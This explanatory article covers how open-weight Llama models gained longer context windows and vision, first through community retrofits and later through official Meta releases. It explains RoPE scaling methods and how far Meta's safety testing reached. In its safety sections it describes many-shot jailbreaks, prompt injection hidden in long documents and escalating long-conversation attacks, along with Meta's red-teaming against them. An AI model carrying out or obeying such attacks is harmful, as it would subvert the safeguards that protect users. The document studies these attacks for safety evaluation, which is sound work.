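# Official vision and long-context releases of open-weight models after community versions

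## How released language models gain vision and longer context

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama models, Alibaba's Qwen models and many of Mistral AI's models. Once people have copied the weights, the developer cannot recall them and has no technical way to control what others add.

Since 2023, developers have repeatedly released open-weight models that handle only text, or only fairly short text, and outsiders have then added vision or longer context. The developers have later published their own versions with the same abilities. This pattern matters for safety because developers test the models they release, and those tests may not cover abilities that others add afterwards.

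A community retrofit is an ability that someone other than the developer adds to released weights by training them further, changing settings or attaching new components. An official re-release is the developer's later version of a released model or model line, with an ability that the earlier version lacked. Both rely on largely the same techniques, most of which are public.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can process at once. Meta's first LLaMA models, released in 2023, had a context window of 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 English words, which a long report or conversation exceeds.

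### How a model represents position

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks in which a step called attention passes information between tokens. For each token, an attention layer computes a query vector and a key vector. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how strongly the second token influences the first. By itself, this product doesn't depend on the tokens' positions, so the network needs a separate signal for word order. Llama models and many others use rotary position embedding (RoPE) to provide it.

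RoPE splits a query or key vector of d numbers into d/2 pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. For a token at position m, it rotates pair i through the angle

m · b^(−2i/d), with i = 0, 1, …, d/2 − 1,

where b is a constant known as the base. Rotation leaves a vector's length unchanged, as *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) notes, so position enters through the angles alone. Write θ for b^(−2i/d), and suppose that a query at position m and a key at position n stood at an angle φ to each other before the rotation. The pair then contributes |q| |k| cos(φ + (m − n)θ) to the dot product. The two positions appear only as a difference, which means that RoPE encodes how far apart two tokens are.

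The pairs turn at very different speeds. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) defines a pair's wavelength as the number of positions it needs for one full turn, 2π · b^(2i/d). In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, d = 128. The fastest pair, i = 0, turns by one radian per token and repeats after about 6.3 positions. With b = 10,000, the slowest pair, i = 63, repeats after about 54,400 positions. With b = 500,000, the base Meta later chose for Llama 3, it repeats after about 2.56 million.

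The range of angles that occurred in training limits the context window. Over LLaMA's 2,048 positions, the slowest-rotating pair of dimensions turns about 13.5 degrees, and 23 of the 64 pairs never complete a turn. At position 8,192, the slowest pair reaches 54 degrees, and training never adjusted the weights for that angle.

LLaMA models fail abruptly on text longer than their 2,048-token window. Chen, Wong and colleagues at Meta measured this in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (2023) using perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token (lower is better). The 7-billion-parameter model scored 7.20 at 2,048 tokens and above 1,000 at 4,096, which is about what an untrained network scores. Beyond the window, the model failed to use even nearby text. It could not answer a question at position 3,000 even when the evidence was at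 position 2,900. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the shape of the attention score, a sum of waves that can stay small over the trained range and become enormous just outside it. When they fitted curves of this form to random points between −1 and 1, the curves passed 8,000 beyond position 2,048.

### Three ways to lengthen the window

Position interpolation, which Chen and colleagues proposed, compresses the positions. To extend a window of L tokens to L′, it replaces position m with m · L/L′ before computing the angles. With L = 2,048 and L′ = 8,192, token 8,000 receives the angles that token 2,000 used to have, and every angle stays within the trained range. The formula also accepts fractional positions. However, compression reduces resolution. In the fastest-rotating pair, the angles of neighbouring tokens now differ by a quarter of a radian instead of a whole one.

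Raising the base b avoids that problem. The fastest pair has i = 0, so its angle does not depend on b, and a higher base slows the other pairs more the slower they already are. A variant called "NTK-aware" scaling sets the new base to b′ = b · s^(d/(d−2)), so that the slowest pair slows by exactly the desired factor s = L′/L. For a fourfold extension, this raises the base from 10,000 to about 40,900. However, some pairs in the middle still reach angles slightly beyond those in training. Peng and colleagues found that s therefore has to be set higher than the desired extension, and that the best base usually has to be found by trial.

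YaRN treats each pair according to how many full turns it makes within the original window. Pairs with more than 32 turns keep their speed, because they separate neighbouring tokens. Pairs with less than one turn slow down by the full factor s, as in position interpolation. For the pairs in between, YaRN blends the two treatments in proportion. Peng and colleagues found by experiment that the thresholds 1 and 32 suit Llama models. In the LLaMA example, the first 17 pairs keep their speed, the last 23 slow down fully, and the 24 in between get a blend. YaRN also multiplies all attention scores by the square of 0.1 · ln(s) + 1, which is about 1.3 for a fourfold extension. This sharpens attention, and Peng and colleagues chose the formula because it gave the lowest perplexity.

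The middle pairs show the difference best. The formulas give these wavelengths, in positions, for an extension from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens with d = 128 and b = 10,000:

| Pair | Original | Compressed positions | Raised base | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fastest) | 6.3 | 25 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 32 | 628 | 2,513 | 1,271 | 2,062 |
| 63 (slowest) | 54,400 | 217,600 | 217,600 | 217,600 |

None of these methods adds weights or changes the architecture. A user can apply any of them by changing a few numbers in a model's settings. A "dynamic" variant adjusts s as the text grows, so short inputs run unchanged. Peng and colleagues report that dynamic scaling with YaRN more than doubles the context window without any training.

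Larger extensions usually require some training on long text. New settings bring the angles back into the range used in training, but the weights have adapted to the old spacing of tokens, and training has not rewarded the model for using information from many thousands of tokens back. Chen and colleagues found that after compression alone, LLaMA's perplexity at 8,192 tokens was under 20, far below 1,000 but far above the original 7.20. It was below the original figure after 200 training steps and reached 6.95 after 1,000 steps. When they trained on long text without new settings, more than 10,000 steps extended the effective window only from 2,048 tokens to 2,560. Developers have a reason to leave long-text training until late, since the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length, and Meta trained Llama 3 on long sequences only in the final stages.

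Groups other than the original developer can manage this much training. Peng and colleagues, of Nous Research, EleutherAI and the University of Geneva, trained Meta's Llama 2, which has a window of 4,096 tokens, for 400 steps on books cut into pieces of about 64,000 tokens. Another 200 steps with a larger scale factor s gave a window of about 128,000. For the smaller of their two models, both stages together took 384 hours of computing time on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor, or two days on eight of them.

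Extending the context window also lowers accuracy on short text. On MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell from 43.8% to 41.7% after its extension to 128,000 tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model fell from 55.8% to 51.9%. Peng and colleagues call the degradation minimal. In their comparison on the older LLaMA, with a sixteenfold extension, position interpolation lowered the MMLU score from 35.7% to 25.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while YaRN lowered it to 30.0%. YaRN without its sharpening of attention did better, at 32.7%. Chen and colleagues had found that perplexity was still improving at the same sixteenfold extension, so good perplexity on long documents is weak evidence that a model still performs as well on other tasks.

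### How a text model gains vision

A language model works on vectors, so it needs images in that form. A vision encoder, a separate network usually trained to match pictures with captions, cuts an image into small patches and outputs a vector for each. These vectors have the wrong size and meaning for the language model, so new layers, together called a vision adapter, must connect the two networks.

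The simplest adapter is a projector. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced it with LLaVA, a vision model that combined two public parts, the image encoder from OpenAI's CLIP and the language model Vicuna, a community refinement of LLaMA. The projector was a single matrix that converted each image vector to the size the language model uses for words. The converted vectors went into the input sequence beside the words of the question, and the language model processed them like any other tokens. The next version, LLaVA-1.5, has a slightly larger projector with two layers, which turn vectors of 1,024 numbers into vectors of 4,096, according to the set-up in *OnceSelect* (2026). An image of 336 by 336 pixels, split into patches of 14 by 14, yields 576 vectors, each of which takes up a place in the context window.

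Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they used 595,000 pairs of images and captions and adjusted only W, keeping the encoder and language model frozen, with their weights unchanged. In the second, they used 158,000 examples of questions and answers about images and adjusted both W and the language model, while the encoder stayed frozen. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, describes most of LLaVA's language model as frozen too, but Liu and colleagues state that they updated it. GPT-4, rather than human annotators, wrote the 158,000 examples from captions and lists of object positions, without access to the pictures. The training ran on eight A100 processors.

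Cross-attention is the main alternative. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper, inserted new layers between the existing layers of a language model. In each new layer, the text supplies the queries and the image supplies the keys and values, so the image takes up no places in the text sequence beyond a marker. Both the vision encoder and the language model stayed frozen. A gate multiplies the output of each new layer by tanh(α), and α starts at zero, so the combined model initially gives exactly the same output as the text model. The visual contribution then grows during training.

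*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes vision experiments in which Meta adopted cross-attention with one change. Meta also trained the encoder, mainly because this improved the recognition of text in images.

| Design | Vision encoder | New connecting layers | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, first stage | frozen | trained | frozen |
| LLaVA, second stage | frozen | trained | trained |
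| Flamingo | frozen | trained | frozen |
| Llama 3 vision experiments | trained | trained | frozen |

The last column matters most for safety. Meta says one advantage of its design is that performance on text-only tasks cannot change. The same reasoning applies to refusals. If a text-only request passes through the same weights as before, the developer's earlier tests on text still apply. LLaVA's second stage changes the weights that produce refusals, so those tests are no longer guaranteed to apply. Many later projects fall between these two designs. *OnceSelect*, for example, uses LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices beside them. Those matrices also act on text, so the model's answers to text can still change.

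### Why safety training may not carry over

Developers teach a chat model to refuse harmful requests by training it on examples. These resemble the inputs the developers expect, which for a text model are mostly short. Even for Llama 3, which Meta built for long inputs, the average example in the general helpfulness part of the fine-tuning data was about 850 tokens long. Experiments are needed to show whether a model trained to refuse a request on such examples also refuses it when it appears in a photograph or at the end of a 300-page document.

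Meta's experience with languages suggests that safety training on text often will not carry over to images. Its researchers found that safety training in English "does not readily transfer to other languages", and they collected separate safety data for each, though some languages did benefit from the training in others. Images differ more from English text than German does, but this is only an analogy. The independent tests that measure what happens with images come later.

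Long context also makes new attacks possible. In a many-shot jailbreak, the attacker fills the input with dozens or hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then adds a real request. Such a prompt would not fit in a window of 2,048 tokens. The Llama 3 paper describes long-context models as vulnerable to this attack unless the developer trains specifically against it. Meta trained Llama 3 on examples of safe answers after such demonstrations, and reports that the defence worked against prompts with 256 demonstrations, with little or no rise in needless refusals. Meta's red team, the staff who attack a model to find its weaknesses, found a related problem in long conversations. Requests could escalate step by step, and once the model had produced forbidden content, it was hard to return it to safe answers. The team expected this problem to become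 more common as windows grew.

A developer can repair at least some of the damage if it has the data and looks for the problem. Someone who lengthens a context window by editing a settings file has not gathered the data or looked for the problem. Liu and colleagues took precautions with LLaVA by adding one filter for harmful text and another for indecent or harmful images. Both filters were separate from the model, so anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filters.

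### Measuring safety, and comparing the cases

The violation rate is the share of test prompts that a model answers in a way its safety policy forbids. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model wrongly declines. Both rates are needed to judge a model, because one that refuses everything has a violation rate of zero. For Llama 3, Meta measured violations with adversarial prompts, which are written to draw out a forbidden answer. It measured false refusals with borderline prompts, which are harmless but sound suspicious, such as a question about how to steal the spotlight from a friend. Meta used more than 4,000 prompts for each language or ability. The prompts are internal, and Meta acknowledges that outsiders cannot reproduce the results.

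An uplift study measures how much a model improves people's performance on a dangerous task over what they achieve without it. Meta ran two for Llama 3. In the first, 62 volunteers from Meta, half of them experts, attempted a hacking challenge with only the internet and then a second, similar challenge with the internet and the largest Llama 3 model. Neither the experts nor the non-experts improved significantly. Because everyone used the model second, practice could have inflated its apparent help, and a slightly harder second challenge could have hidden some of it. The other study had a control group. Teams of two spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with Llama 3 as well, and specialists scored the plans. Again there was no significant uplift. Such a result applies only to the model abilities that participants could use,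 so a study in which nobody could show the model a photograph of laboratory equipment can't measure what image input would have added.

Four questions apply to every case: what outsiders had built and when, how the developer made its official version, which safety tests of the new ability it published, and whether it had anticipated the community versions.

"Anticipated" can mean announced, acknowledged or tested for. A developer announced an ability if it said it would add the ability itself. The Llama 3 paper, for example, describes vision models that were "still under development and not yet ready for release". A developer acknowledged community versions if its documents mention that others might add the ability or already had. It tested for them if it assessed the earlier weights with the ability added, for instance by attaching a vision encoder to its own text model and measuring the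 violation rate on images before release. A company can easily announce an ability without acknowledging community versions or testing for them, but only testing provides information about how the earlier weights behave once someone has extended them.

A community version that came first did not necessarily prompt the official one. Just before publishing their method of compressing positions, Chen and colleagues at Meta learned that a pseudonymous developer, kaiokendev, had already described the same method in a blog post and used it to extend a context window from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens. According to their paper, the two had worked in parallel, although someone going by dates alone would conclude that Meta had copied the idea. Showing influence requires further evidence, such as a citation, shared code or a statement by the developer.

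The other caution is that a developer may have tested the safety of a new ability without publishing the result. Companies run more evaluations than they publish, and a model card, the document that comes with a model and describes its training, uses, test results and limits, may be a page or two long. The public record does show whether someone who downloads the weights can find out the result.

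## Llama 1, Llama 2 and Code Llama: the first long-context versions

Meta released its first LLaMA models in February 2023, with a context window of 2,048 tokens, and Llama 2 in July, with a window of 4,096. By the end of September, people outside Meta had released downloadable versions of Llama 2 with windows of 100,000 tokens or more. Meta had also built long-context versions, but it appears to have released only the ones for writing code that year.

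### June and July 2023: longer windows for LLaMA

The pseudonymous developer kaiokendev made one of the earliest community versions, SuperHOT, in June 2023. It extended LLaMA's context window to about 8,000 tokens by compressing positions, with some LoRA training to help the model adjust. At the end of the month, Chen and colleagues at Meta published work that applied the same idea on a much larger scale. They extended the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models to as many as 32,768 tokens, the 33-billion model to 16,384 and the 65-billion model to 8,192.

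Each of Meta's extensions took 1,000 training steps. Extending the three smaller models to 8,192 tokens took 32 A100 GPUs, and all other runs used 128, mainly because long inputs use so much memory. With 64 texts per step, a run at 8,192 tokens covered about half a billion tokens. After only 200 steps, the models Chen and colleagues tested could recover a five-digit number from anywhere in the new window, although passing required only two successes in ten attempts.

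Chen and colleagues name SuperHOT under the heading "Concurrent work" and write that they learned of kaiokendev's blog post "right before our release". They add that the open-source community had taken up the idea on Reddit and GitHub, where training with LoRA "also seems to work well". They say that, for their own part, they trained all the weights in models of up to 65 billion parameters and gave a theoretical argument that compressed positions keep attention scores stable.

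This is direct evidence that by late June 2023 researchers at Meta knew of a community retrofit and knew that others were copying it. The passage covers only method and credit. Chen and colleagues tested the extended models on reading comprehension, common sense and summarisation, but the main text of the paper has no safety tests. EleutherAI, the research group that later worked on YaRN, credits the method to kaiokendev as well as to Chen and colleagues.

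Within days, another pseudonymous developer, bloc97, found a way to extend the context window without training. In a post on LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines, bloc97 described "NTK-aware" scaling, which raises RoPE's base instead of compressing positions. The post refers to Meta's paper, so it came later, and other developers were using the method by 5 July. The method required changing three lines of code. On 40 texts of more than 12,000 tokens, it lengthened the window of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA as much as a fourfold compression did, with a much smaller increase in perplexity.

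The method spread quickly. A contributor to a Chinese version of LLaMA, airaria (2023), had just added position interpolation to the project's code in *Extend context size without fine-tuning*. After finding that bloc97's method did better up to at least 6,000 tokens, airaria switched to it and made the scaling factor depend on the length of the input. Llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, gained two command-line options for the same purpose.

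From then on, a long-context Llama did not have to be a separate model with its own name and download page. Users could also extend the context window of a chat model that its developer had trained to refuse harmful requests but had tested only at the original length.

How well such a model worked is less certain. Meta later raised the base to 1,000,000 in a 7-billion-parameter coding model without further training, and the model then failed every attempt to retrieve a value from a text of 8,000 tokens. This does not refute bloc97's result, because bloc97 used a setting equivalent to a base of only about 83,000 and measured perplexity, not retrieval. Still, some models extended without training may have been less capable than their users believed.

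### August 2023: Code Llama

Meta's first public long-context models were specialised for programming. *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of models that Meta made from Llama 2 and released as weights in August 2023, under the same licence as Llama 2. The first three sizes had 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters. A long context window is useful to programmers because a software project can contain many files that refer to one another.

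Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens, mostly code, and then training it separately on long inputs. For this second stage, Meta raised RoPE's base from 10,000 to 1,000,000 and used sequences of 16,384 tokens. The published settings imply about 6 billion tokens of long-input training for the smallest model, 20 billion for the middle one and 11 billion for the largest. Meta trained the Instruct versions, which are meant to follow users' requests, after this stage.

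Meta advertised a 100,000-token window for Code Llama, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the 16,384 tokens used in training. Perplexity on large source files kept falling up to about 100,000 tokens, but retrieval broke down much earlier. In 24,000-token prompts, the 34-billion-parameter model found a hidden value 81% of the time when it was at the very start and never when it was a fifth of the way in. Even at 16,000 tokens, the smallest Instruct model found a value at the start only 7% of the time.

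A 70-billion-parameter Code Llama followed months later. Meta gave the long-context training only to its base version, so the largest Instruct model went without.

Code Llama is only a partial counterpart to the community versions because it is a programming model. SuperHOT and its successors extended general-purpose models, which people used for conversation, fiction and documents. Code Llama was of little use to someone who wanted an official Llama for a long legal contract.

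### August and September 2023: Llama 2

Outsiders had meanwhile moved on to Llama 2. *Giraffe* (2023), a study of ways to lengthen context windows, was almost finished when Meta released Llama 2, and its appendix reports a quick trial of the model. Llama 2 could still answer some retrieval questions at 22,000 tokens with positions compressed eightfold, though accuracy declined with length. The company Together published a 7-billion-parameter version with a 32,000-token window.

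The YaRN versions, which Peng and colleagues released around the beginning of September, had the longest context windows, at up to 128,000 tokens. They report training on about 0.1% as much data as the original model used, or roughly 2 billion tokens for Llama 2, and needing a tenth of the tokens that earlier methods used. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) tested these versions on RULER, a set of retrieval tasks in long texts, and described the extension as "somewhat effective". Models tended to do worst at the full length of their new windows.

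LongLoRA, from researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and MIT, followed later in September and reduced the hardware needed to extend a model's context. During training, it splits a long text into groups and computes attention only within each group. Half of the attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, use groups shifted by half a group's length, so information can still pass between groups. After training, the model uses ordinary attention again. On a single machine with eight A100s, the method extended the context of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 100,000 tokens and that of the 70-billion-parameter model to 32,000.

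Meta described its own general-purpose version the same month in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained Llama 2 on another 400 billion tokens, a fifth of its original training and about 200 times what YaRN used. They trained the two smaller models on sequences of 32,768 tokens and the two larger ones on 16,384. Like Code Llama, which Xiong and Liu had also worked on, these models have a higher RoPE base than the original Llama 2; theirs is 500,000. Meta called them Llama 2 Long in the paper but did not announce a release of the weights there, and they appear to have stayed inside the company. Llama 3.1, in July 2024, was the first general-purpose Llama with an official long window that outsiders could download.

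| Version | Date in 2023 | Window, in tokens | Long-context training | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperHOT | June | 8,000 | LoRA | yes |
| Meta's position interpolation | June | 8,192 to 32,768 | 1,000 steps on 32 or 128 A100s | none announced |
| "NTK-aware" scaling | June or July | 8,000 and more | none | not needed |
| Code Llama (7, 13 and 34 billion) | August | 16,384 in training, up to 100,000 in use | about 6 to 20 billion tokens | yes |
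| YaRN versions of Llama 2 | September | up to 128,000 | about 2 billion tokens | yes |
| LongLoRA versions of Llama 2 | September | 32,000 to 100,000 | one machine with eight A100s | yes |
| Llama 2 Long | September | 16,384 or 32,768 | 400 billion tokens | none announced |

Despite the extra training, Meta's lead over the community versions was uneven. Xiong and colleagues compared the models on questions about long documents, with every prompt cut to at most 16,384 tokens. On QuALITY, a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Long scored 43.2%, Together's version 41.2% and the YaRN version 32.3%. On NarrativeQA, which asks about books and film scripts, Together's version scored higher than Meta's. Together had also trained on worked examples of such tasks, so the comparison isn't quite fair to Meta. Meta's advantage over YaRN also doesn't come from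 length alone, since Xiong and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of their new training data to its quality.

### Safety tests of the two Meta families

Meta tested the chat versions of both families on the same three public benchmarks. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that many people get wrong because of a false belief, and its score here is the share of answers that are both true and informative. ToxiGen measures how often a model produces hateful text about minority groups. BOLD measures how positive or negative a model's tone is when it writes about different groups of people, with zero as neutral.

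| Chat model | Parameters | TruthfulQA (higher is better) | ToxiGen (lower is better) | BOLD (nearer zero is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 34 billion | 67.20% | 0.02% | 0.46 |
| Code Llama Instruct | 34 billion | 47.37% | 0.00% | 0.45 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 70 billion | 64.14% | 0.01% | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 Long Chat | 70 billion | 60.95% | 0.00% | 0.40 |

The fall in truthfulness is large for Code Llama and small for Llama 2 Long, at about 26 questions. Neither fall can be confidently attributed to the longer window. Code Llama was trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of code before its long-context stage, which probably explains more of its loss than the longer window does. A bigger problem is that all three benchmarks use short prompts, so they test whether the extra training damaged a model's behaviour on ordinary inputs, but not how it behaves after 15,000 tokens. They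 also don't measure refusals of harmful requests, so neither paper reports anything like a violation rate.

Rozière and colleagues were concerned that Code Llama could help people write malicious code. Twenty-five Meta employees, including specialists in malware and in attacking computer systems, took part in three red-team exercises. They concentrated on requests that could serve either harmful or innocent purposes. For example, the model refused to help write ransomware but supplied a script that encrypts every file in a user's home directory, which also has innocent uses. Some of the specialists doubted that such help mattered much, because working malware is easy to find online and writing the code is seldom the hard part.

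Meta then used a safety scoring model built for Llama 2 to rate answers to the red team's prompts for malicious code. Code Llama's answers tended to score as safer than ChatGPT's. The scoring model may have favoured Code Llama, because part of Code Llama's training data came from the same safety programme as the scoring model. The red team also looked for needless refusals and found a few. The paper's account of these exercises does not mention long inputs, although Meta advertised the long context window as a feature.

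Xiong and colleagues warn that long-context models face a higher risk of jailbreaks, particularly through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads. No public safety benchmark for long inputs existed, so Meta's testers gave the Llama 2 Long chat model long material, such as extended conversations, followed by requests about terrorism, human trafficking, self-harm and similar subjects. They checked the answers manually and "did not observe significant risks" compared with Llama 2 Chat.

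The test was sensibly designed and addressed the right question, because Meta had reused Llama 2's short prompts for the model's safety training, and the long examples it added were questions and answers about documents. But the one-paragraph report of the test omits the number of prompts, the length of the inputs and how often the model complied, so nobody can compare the result with a later one. Outsiders apparently could not obtain the model Meta tested this way. Anyone could download Code Llama, but Meta described no long inputs in its published safety tests for that model.

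### What Meta knew about the community versions

All three Meta papers acknowledge work by outsiders. Rozière and colleagues do so in a footnote, at least in the later edition that covers the 70-billion-parameter model. They write that bloc97 had proposed raising the base "concurrently to our work" and had applied the change to LLaMA without further training. Xiong and colleagues also write that the LocalLLaMA forum suggested the idea at about the same time.

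These acknowledgements came later, so they don't show whether Meta foresaw longer context windows when it released LLaMA in February. But by the time Meta released Llama 2 in July, some of its researchers had known for about three weeks that a hobbyist had quadrupled the previous model's window, and had themselves shown how little training this took. It is unknown whether the people who prepared the Llama 2 release took that into account.

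Meta also had access to community versions. Xiong and colleagues tested how well the YaRN and Together models read long documents, but left both out of their safety comparison, which set Llama 2 Long beside commercial chatbots and two unrelated open-weight models. They had a reason to leave out YaRN's versions of Llama 2, which were base models with no training in refusing requests. But ToxiGen works on base models too. A month earlier, Rozière and colleagues had published a ToxiGen result for the original 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which produced toxic text in 21% of cases, so Meta had both the test and a baseline for the YaRN version.

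## Llama 3.1 and the 128,000-token context window

Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024 in two sizes, with 8 billion (8B) and 70 billion (70B) parameters. Both had a context window of 8,192 tokens, twice that of Llama 2. Eleven days later, the startup Gradient published a version of the 8B chat model with a window of more than a million tokens. Meta released its own long-context models, Llama 3.1, on 23 July, with a window of 128,000 tokens and a third size, 405B.

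### What Meta promised in April

Meta planned to lengthen Llama 3's context window before Gradient did so. When it announced Llama 3, Meta (2024) promised "a much longer context window" over the coming months, along with more languages, multimodality and a model with more than 400 billion parameters, which was still in training. It said it was releasing the smaller models early so that people could use them "while they are still in development".

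Meta also encouraged people to modify the models, and had helped develop torchtune, a software library for this. However, neither the announcement nor the model card mentions that someone might lengthen the window. The card, as reproduced in *Quants for Llama-3 8B Gradient Instruct 1048k* on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, does cover a similar change, adapting the models to languages other than English. Meta allows this if developers comply with the licence, but warns that its own testing covered only English. The closest the card comes to addressing longer inputs is a general request that developers "perform safety testing and tuning tailored to their specific applications".

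The card describes several safety tests of the April models. Meta's red teams attacked the models, specialists assessed risks to children, and cybersecurity tests measured how readily the models helped with cyberattacks. Outside experts ran an uplift test on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the card doesn't give the result. None of the tests the card describes used a longer context window.

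By then, ten months had passed since SuperHOT, and three Meta papers had credited outsiders with ways of lengthening LLaMA's context window. Meta had announced the ability to handle longer contexts, but in its release documents it neither acknowledged community versions nor reported testing for them.

### Gradient's million-token models

Gradient builds AI assistants for businesses, and the cloud company Crusoe supplied the computing power for its long-context model. VentureBeat's *How Gradient created an open LLM with a million-token context window* describes very long windows as mostly limited at the time to private models such as Google's Gemini, which could take a million tokens. In its slides, Crusoe praises Llama 3's performance but complains that its window held "only 12 pages of text".

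A list last updated on 13 June 2024 included six long-context versions of Llama 3 from Gradient. The three 8B models had windows of 262,000, 1,048,000 and 4,194,000 tokens, and the three 70B models had windows of 262,000, 524,000 and 1,048,000. The 262,000-token 8B version was online by 29 April, according to the edit history in Hugging Face's *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-262k*. In *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-Gradient-1048k* (2024), the hosting service Featherless gives 29 April as the publication date of the 1,048,000-token 8B version. Gradient uploaded the 4,194,000-token version on 4 May.

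Gradient trained the 8B model in stages, each starting from the result of the one before:

| Window, in tokens | RoPE base | Training tokens | Processors (Nvidia L40S) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 15.3 million | 63 million | 8 | 3 h 22 min |
| 262,144 | 207 million | 101 million | 32 | 9 h 15 min |
| 524,288 | 1.06 billion | 419 million | 512 | 1 h 1 min |
| 1,048,576 | 2.80 billion | 839 million | 512 | 1 h 27 min |

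The four stages used 1.4 billion tokens in total, less than 0.01% of the number Meta used to train Llama 3 originally. The last stage may have been smaller than listed on Gradient's model card, because the batch size and number of steps given there multiply to 419 million tokens, half the listed figure. In that case the total would be about 1.0 billion. The four stages took 15 hours and used about 1,600 hours of processor time. Meta used 1.3 million hours on a more powerful type of processor to train the original 8B model.

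The main change to the model was a much higher RoPE base than Meta's 500,000. For a 128-fold extension, the "NTK-aware" formula gives about 69 million, and Gradient's final value is 40 times that. Gradient used the formula only as a starting point and then searched for better values by experiment, as Peng and colleagues had found necessary.

Training on such long texts also required special software. Gradient built on EasyContext, a public library that uses ring attention. Each processor holds one part of the text and passes its keys and values around a ring, so that every part can attend to the others. Gradient says rearranging the network connections between processors made training 33 times faster, though the later stages also used at least 16 times as many processors.

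Gradient started from Meta's Instruct model, which had already learned to refuse harmful requests. It then trained the model on long texts made from SlimPajama, a public text collection, and on a set of chat examples. On 3 May, Gradient fine-tuned the model further to improve its behaviour as an assistant. Any of these later steps could have weakened the refusals that Meta had tested.

Gradient doesn't say in its card whether it did. The evaluation is a "needle in a haystack" test, in which the model must find an eight-digit number hidden in a long text. The card contains no safety test by Gradient. Directly below Gradient's description on the Hugging Face page is Meta's card for the original model, which describes Meta's red-teaming and safety measures. A reader could easily mistake these for statements about the million-token version, which did not exist when Meta wrote them.

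In practice, few people could use the full window. The model has to store keys and values for every token, which takes about 131,000 bytes per token at the usual 16-bit precision, based on the dimensions Meta published for the 8B model. In addition to the memory for the model itself, a text of 8,192 tokens therefore needs about 1 gigabyte, one of 1,048,576 tokens about 137 gigabytes, and one of 4,194,304 tokens about 550 gigabytes. Featherless lists the million-token model with a window of only 8,000 tokens. Still, someone with a good graphics card could run Gradient's 8B models at several times the original length.

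The 8B versions were also the most popular. Some time after October 2024, Gradient's list on Hugging Face showed counts of about 11,800 for the 8B model with a 1,048,000-token context window and 8,900 for the one with a 262,000-token window. Such counts on Hugging Face are usually monthly downloads. The other four models each had a count below 50.

Others needed far less hardware than Gradient. Hugging Face's *Llama 3 8B 64K* describes how a developer with the username winglian extended the 8B model to 64,000 tokens by training it on 300 million tokens, in texts of only 6,000 to 8,000 tokens each. The method, called PoSE, skips ahead in the position numbers within a short text, so the model trains on the angles of a long text without processing one.

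### How Meta reached 128,000 tokens

Meta lengthened the context window during pre-training, before it taught the models to follow instructions or refuse requests. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how the 405B model's window grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six stages, which used about 800 billion training tokens in total. Before moving on from each stage, Meta checked that the model had fully recovered its performance on short texts and solved needle-in-a-haystack tests perfectly at the new length.

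Meta's 800 billion training tokens are about 570 times Gradient's 1.4 billion, but the figures are not directly comparable. Meta's is for the 405B model, and Gradient's is for the 8B. Meta says it used "similar recipes" for its two smaller models but does not give their token counts. The target context lengths also differ. Gradient's model had passed a 128,000-token context by the end of its second stage, after 164 million training tokens, so the gap at that length is far larger than 570 times. However, Meta's long-context stage continued general pre-training, so the 800 billion tokens presumably also improved the model's knowledge and language.

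The two companies also judged success differently. Gradient showed that its model could find a number, while Meta also required short-text performance to recover. Meta reported results for the finished models on needle tests and several long-document benchmarks. On multiple-choice questions about novels, the 8B model scored 65.1%, the 70B model 78.2% and the 405B model 83.4%. All three found a single hidden item every time, so the needle test does not show the differences in comprehension that appear in the multiple-choice scores.

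*LongRoPE2*, a later paper by researchers at Microsoft and two Chinese universities, reports extending the April 8B model to an effective window of 128,000 tokens with 10 billion tokens of training, while keeping over 98.5% of its performance on short texts. According to the paper, Meta's approach used 80 times as many tokens and failed to reach the target length. That would be 800 billion tokens, Meta's figure for the 405B model, so this comparison also seems to mix model sizes, but the finding about effective length does not depend on the token count.

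When Meta used only short examples for instruction training, its long-context models lost much of their ability to handle long texts. Having people write long examples was impractical because each one would have required reading hundreds of pages, so Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 generate questions and summaries from long documents, as well as programming tasks that span many files. The models performed best when these made up about 0.1% of the examples. Because they averaged 38,000 tokens each, they accounted for about 5% of the tokens in the instruction-training data.

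### Safety tests with long inputs

Meta did its safety training after lengthening the context window, so it could defend against many-shot jailbreaks by training the models to answer safely after demonstrations of unsafe behaviour. Meta says the defence worked even against 256 demonstrations.

Meta used two tests to check the result. The first was a many-shot attack in which the final request was unrelated to the demonstrations before it. The second gave the model a long document containing information that someone could misuse, followed by requests related to it. One of Meta's examples pairs a document about the Irish Republican Army with a request to use its contents to infiltrate and manipulate the organisation. The second test is closer to ordinary use, since people often upload a document and ask about it. It also included harmless questions to measure false refusals.

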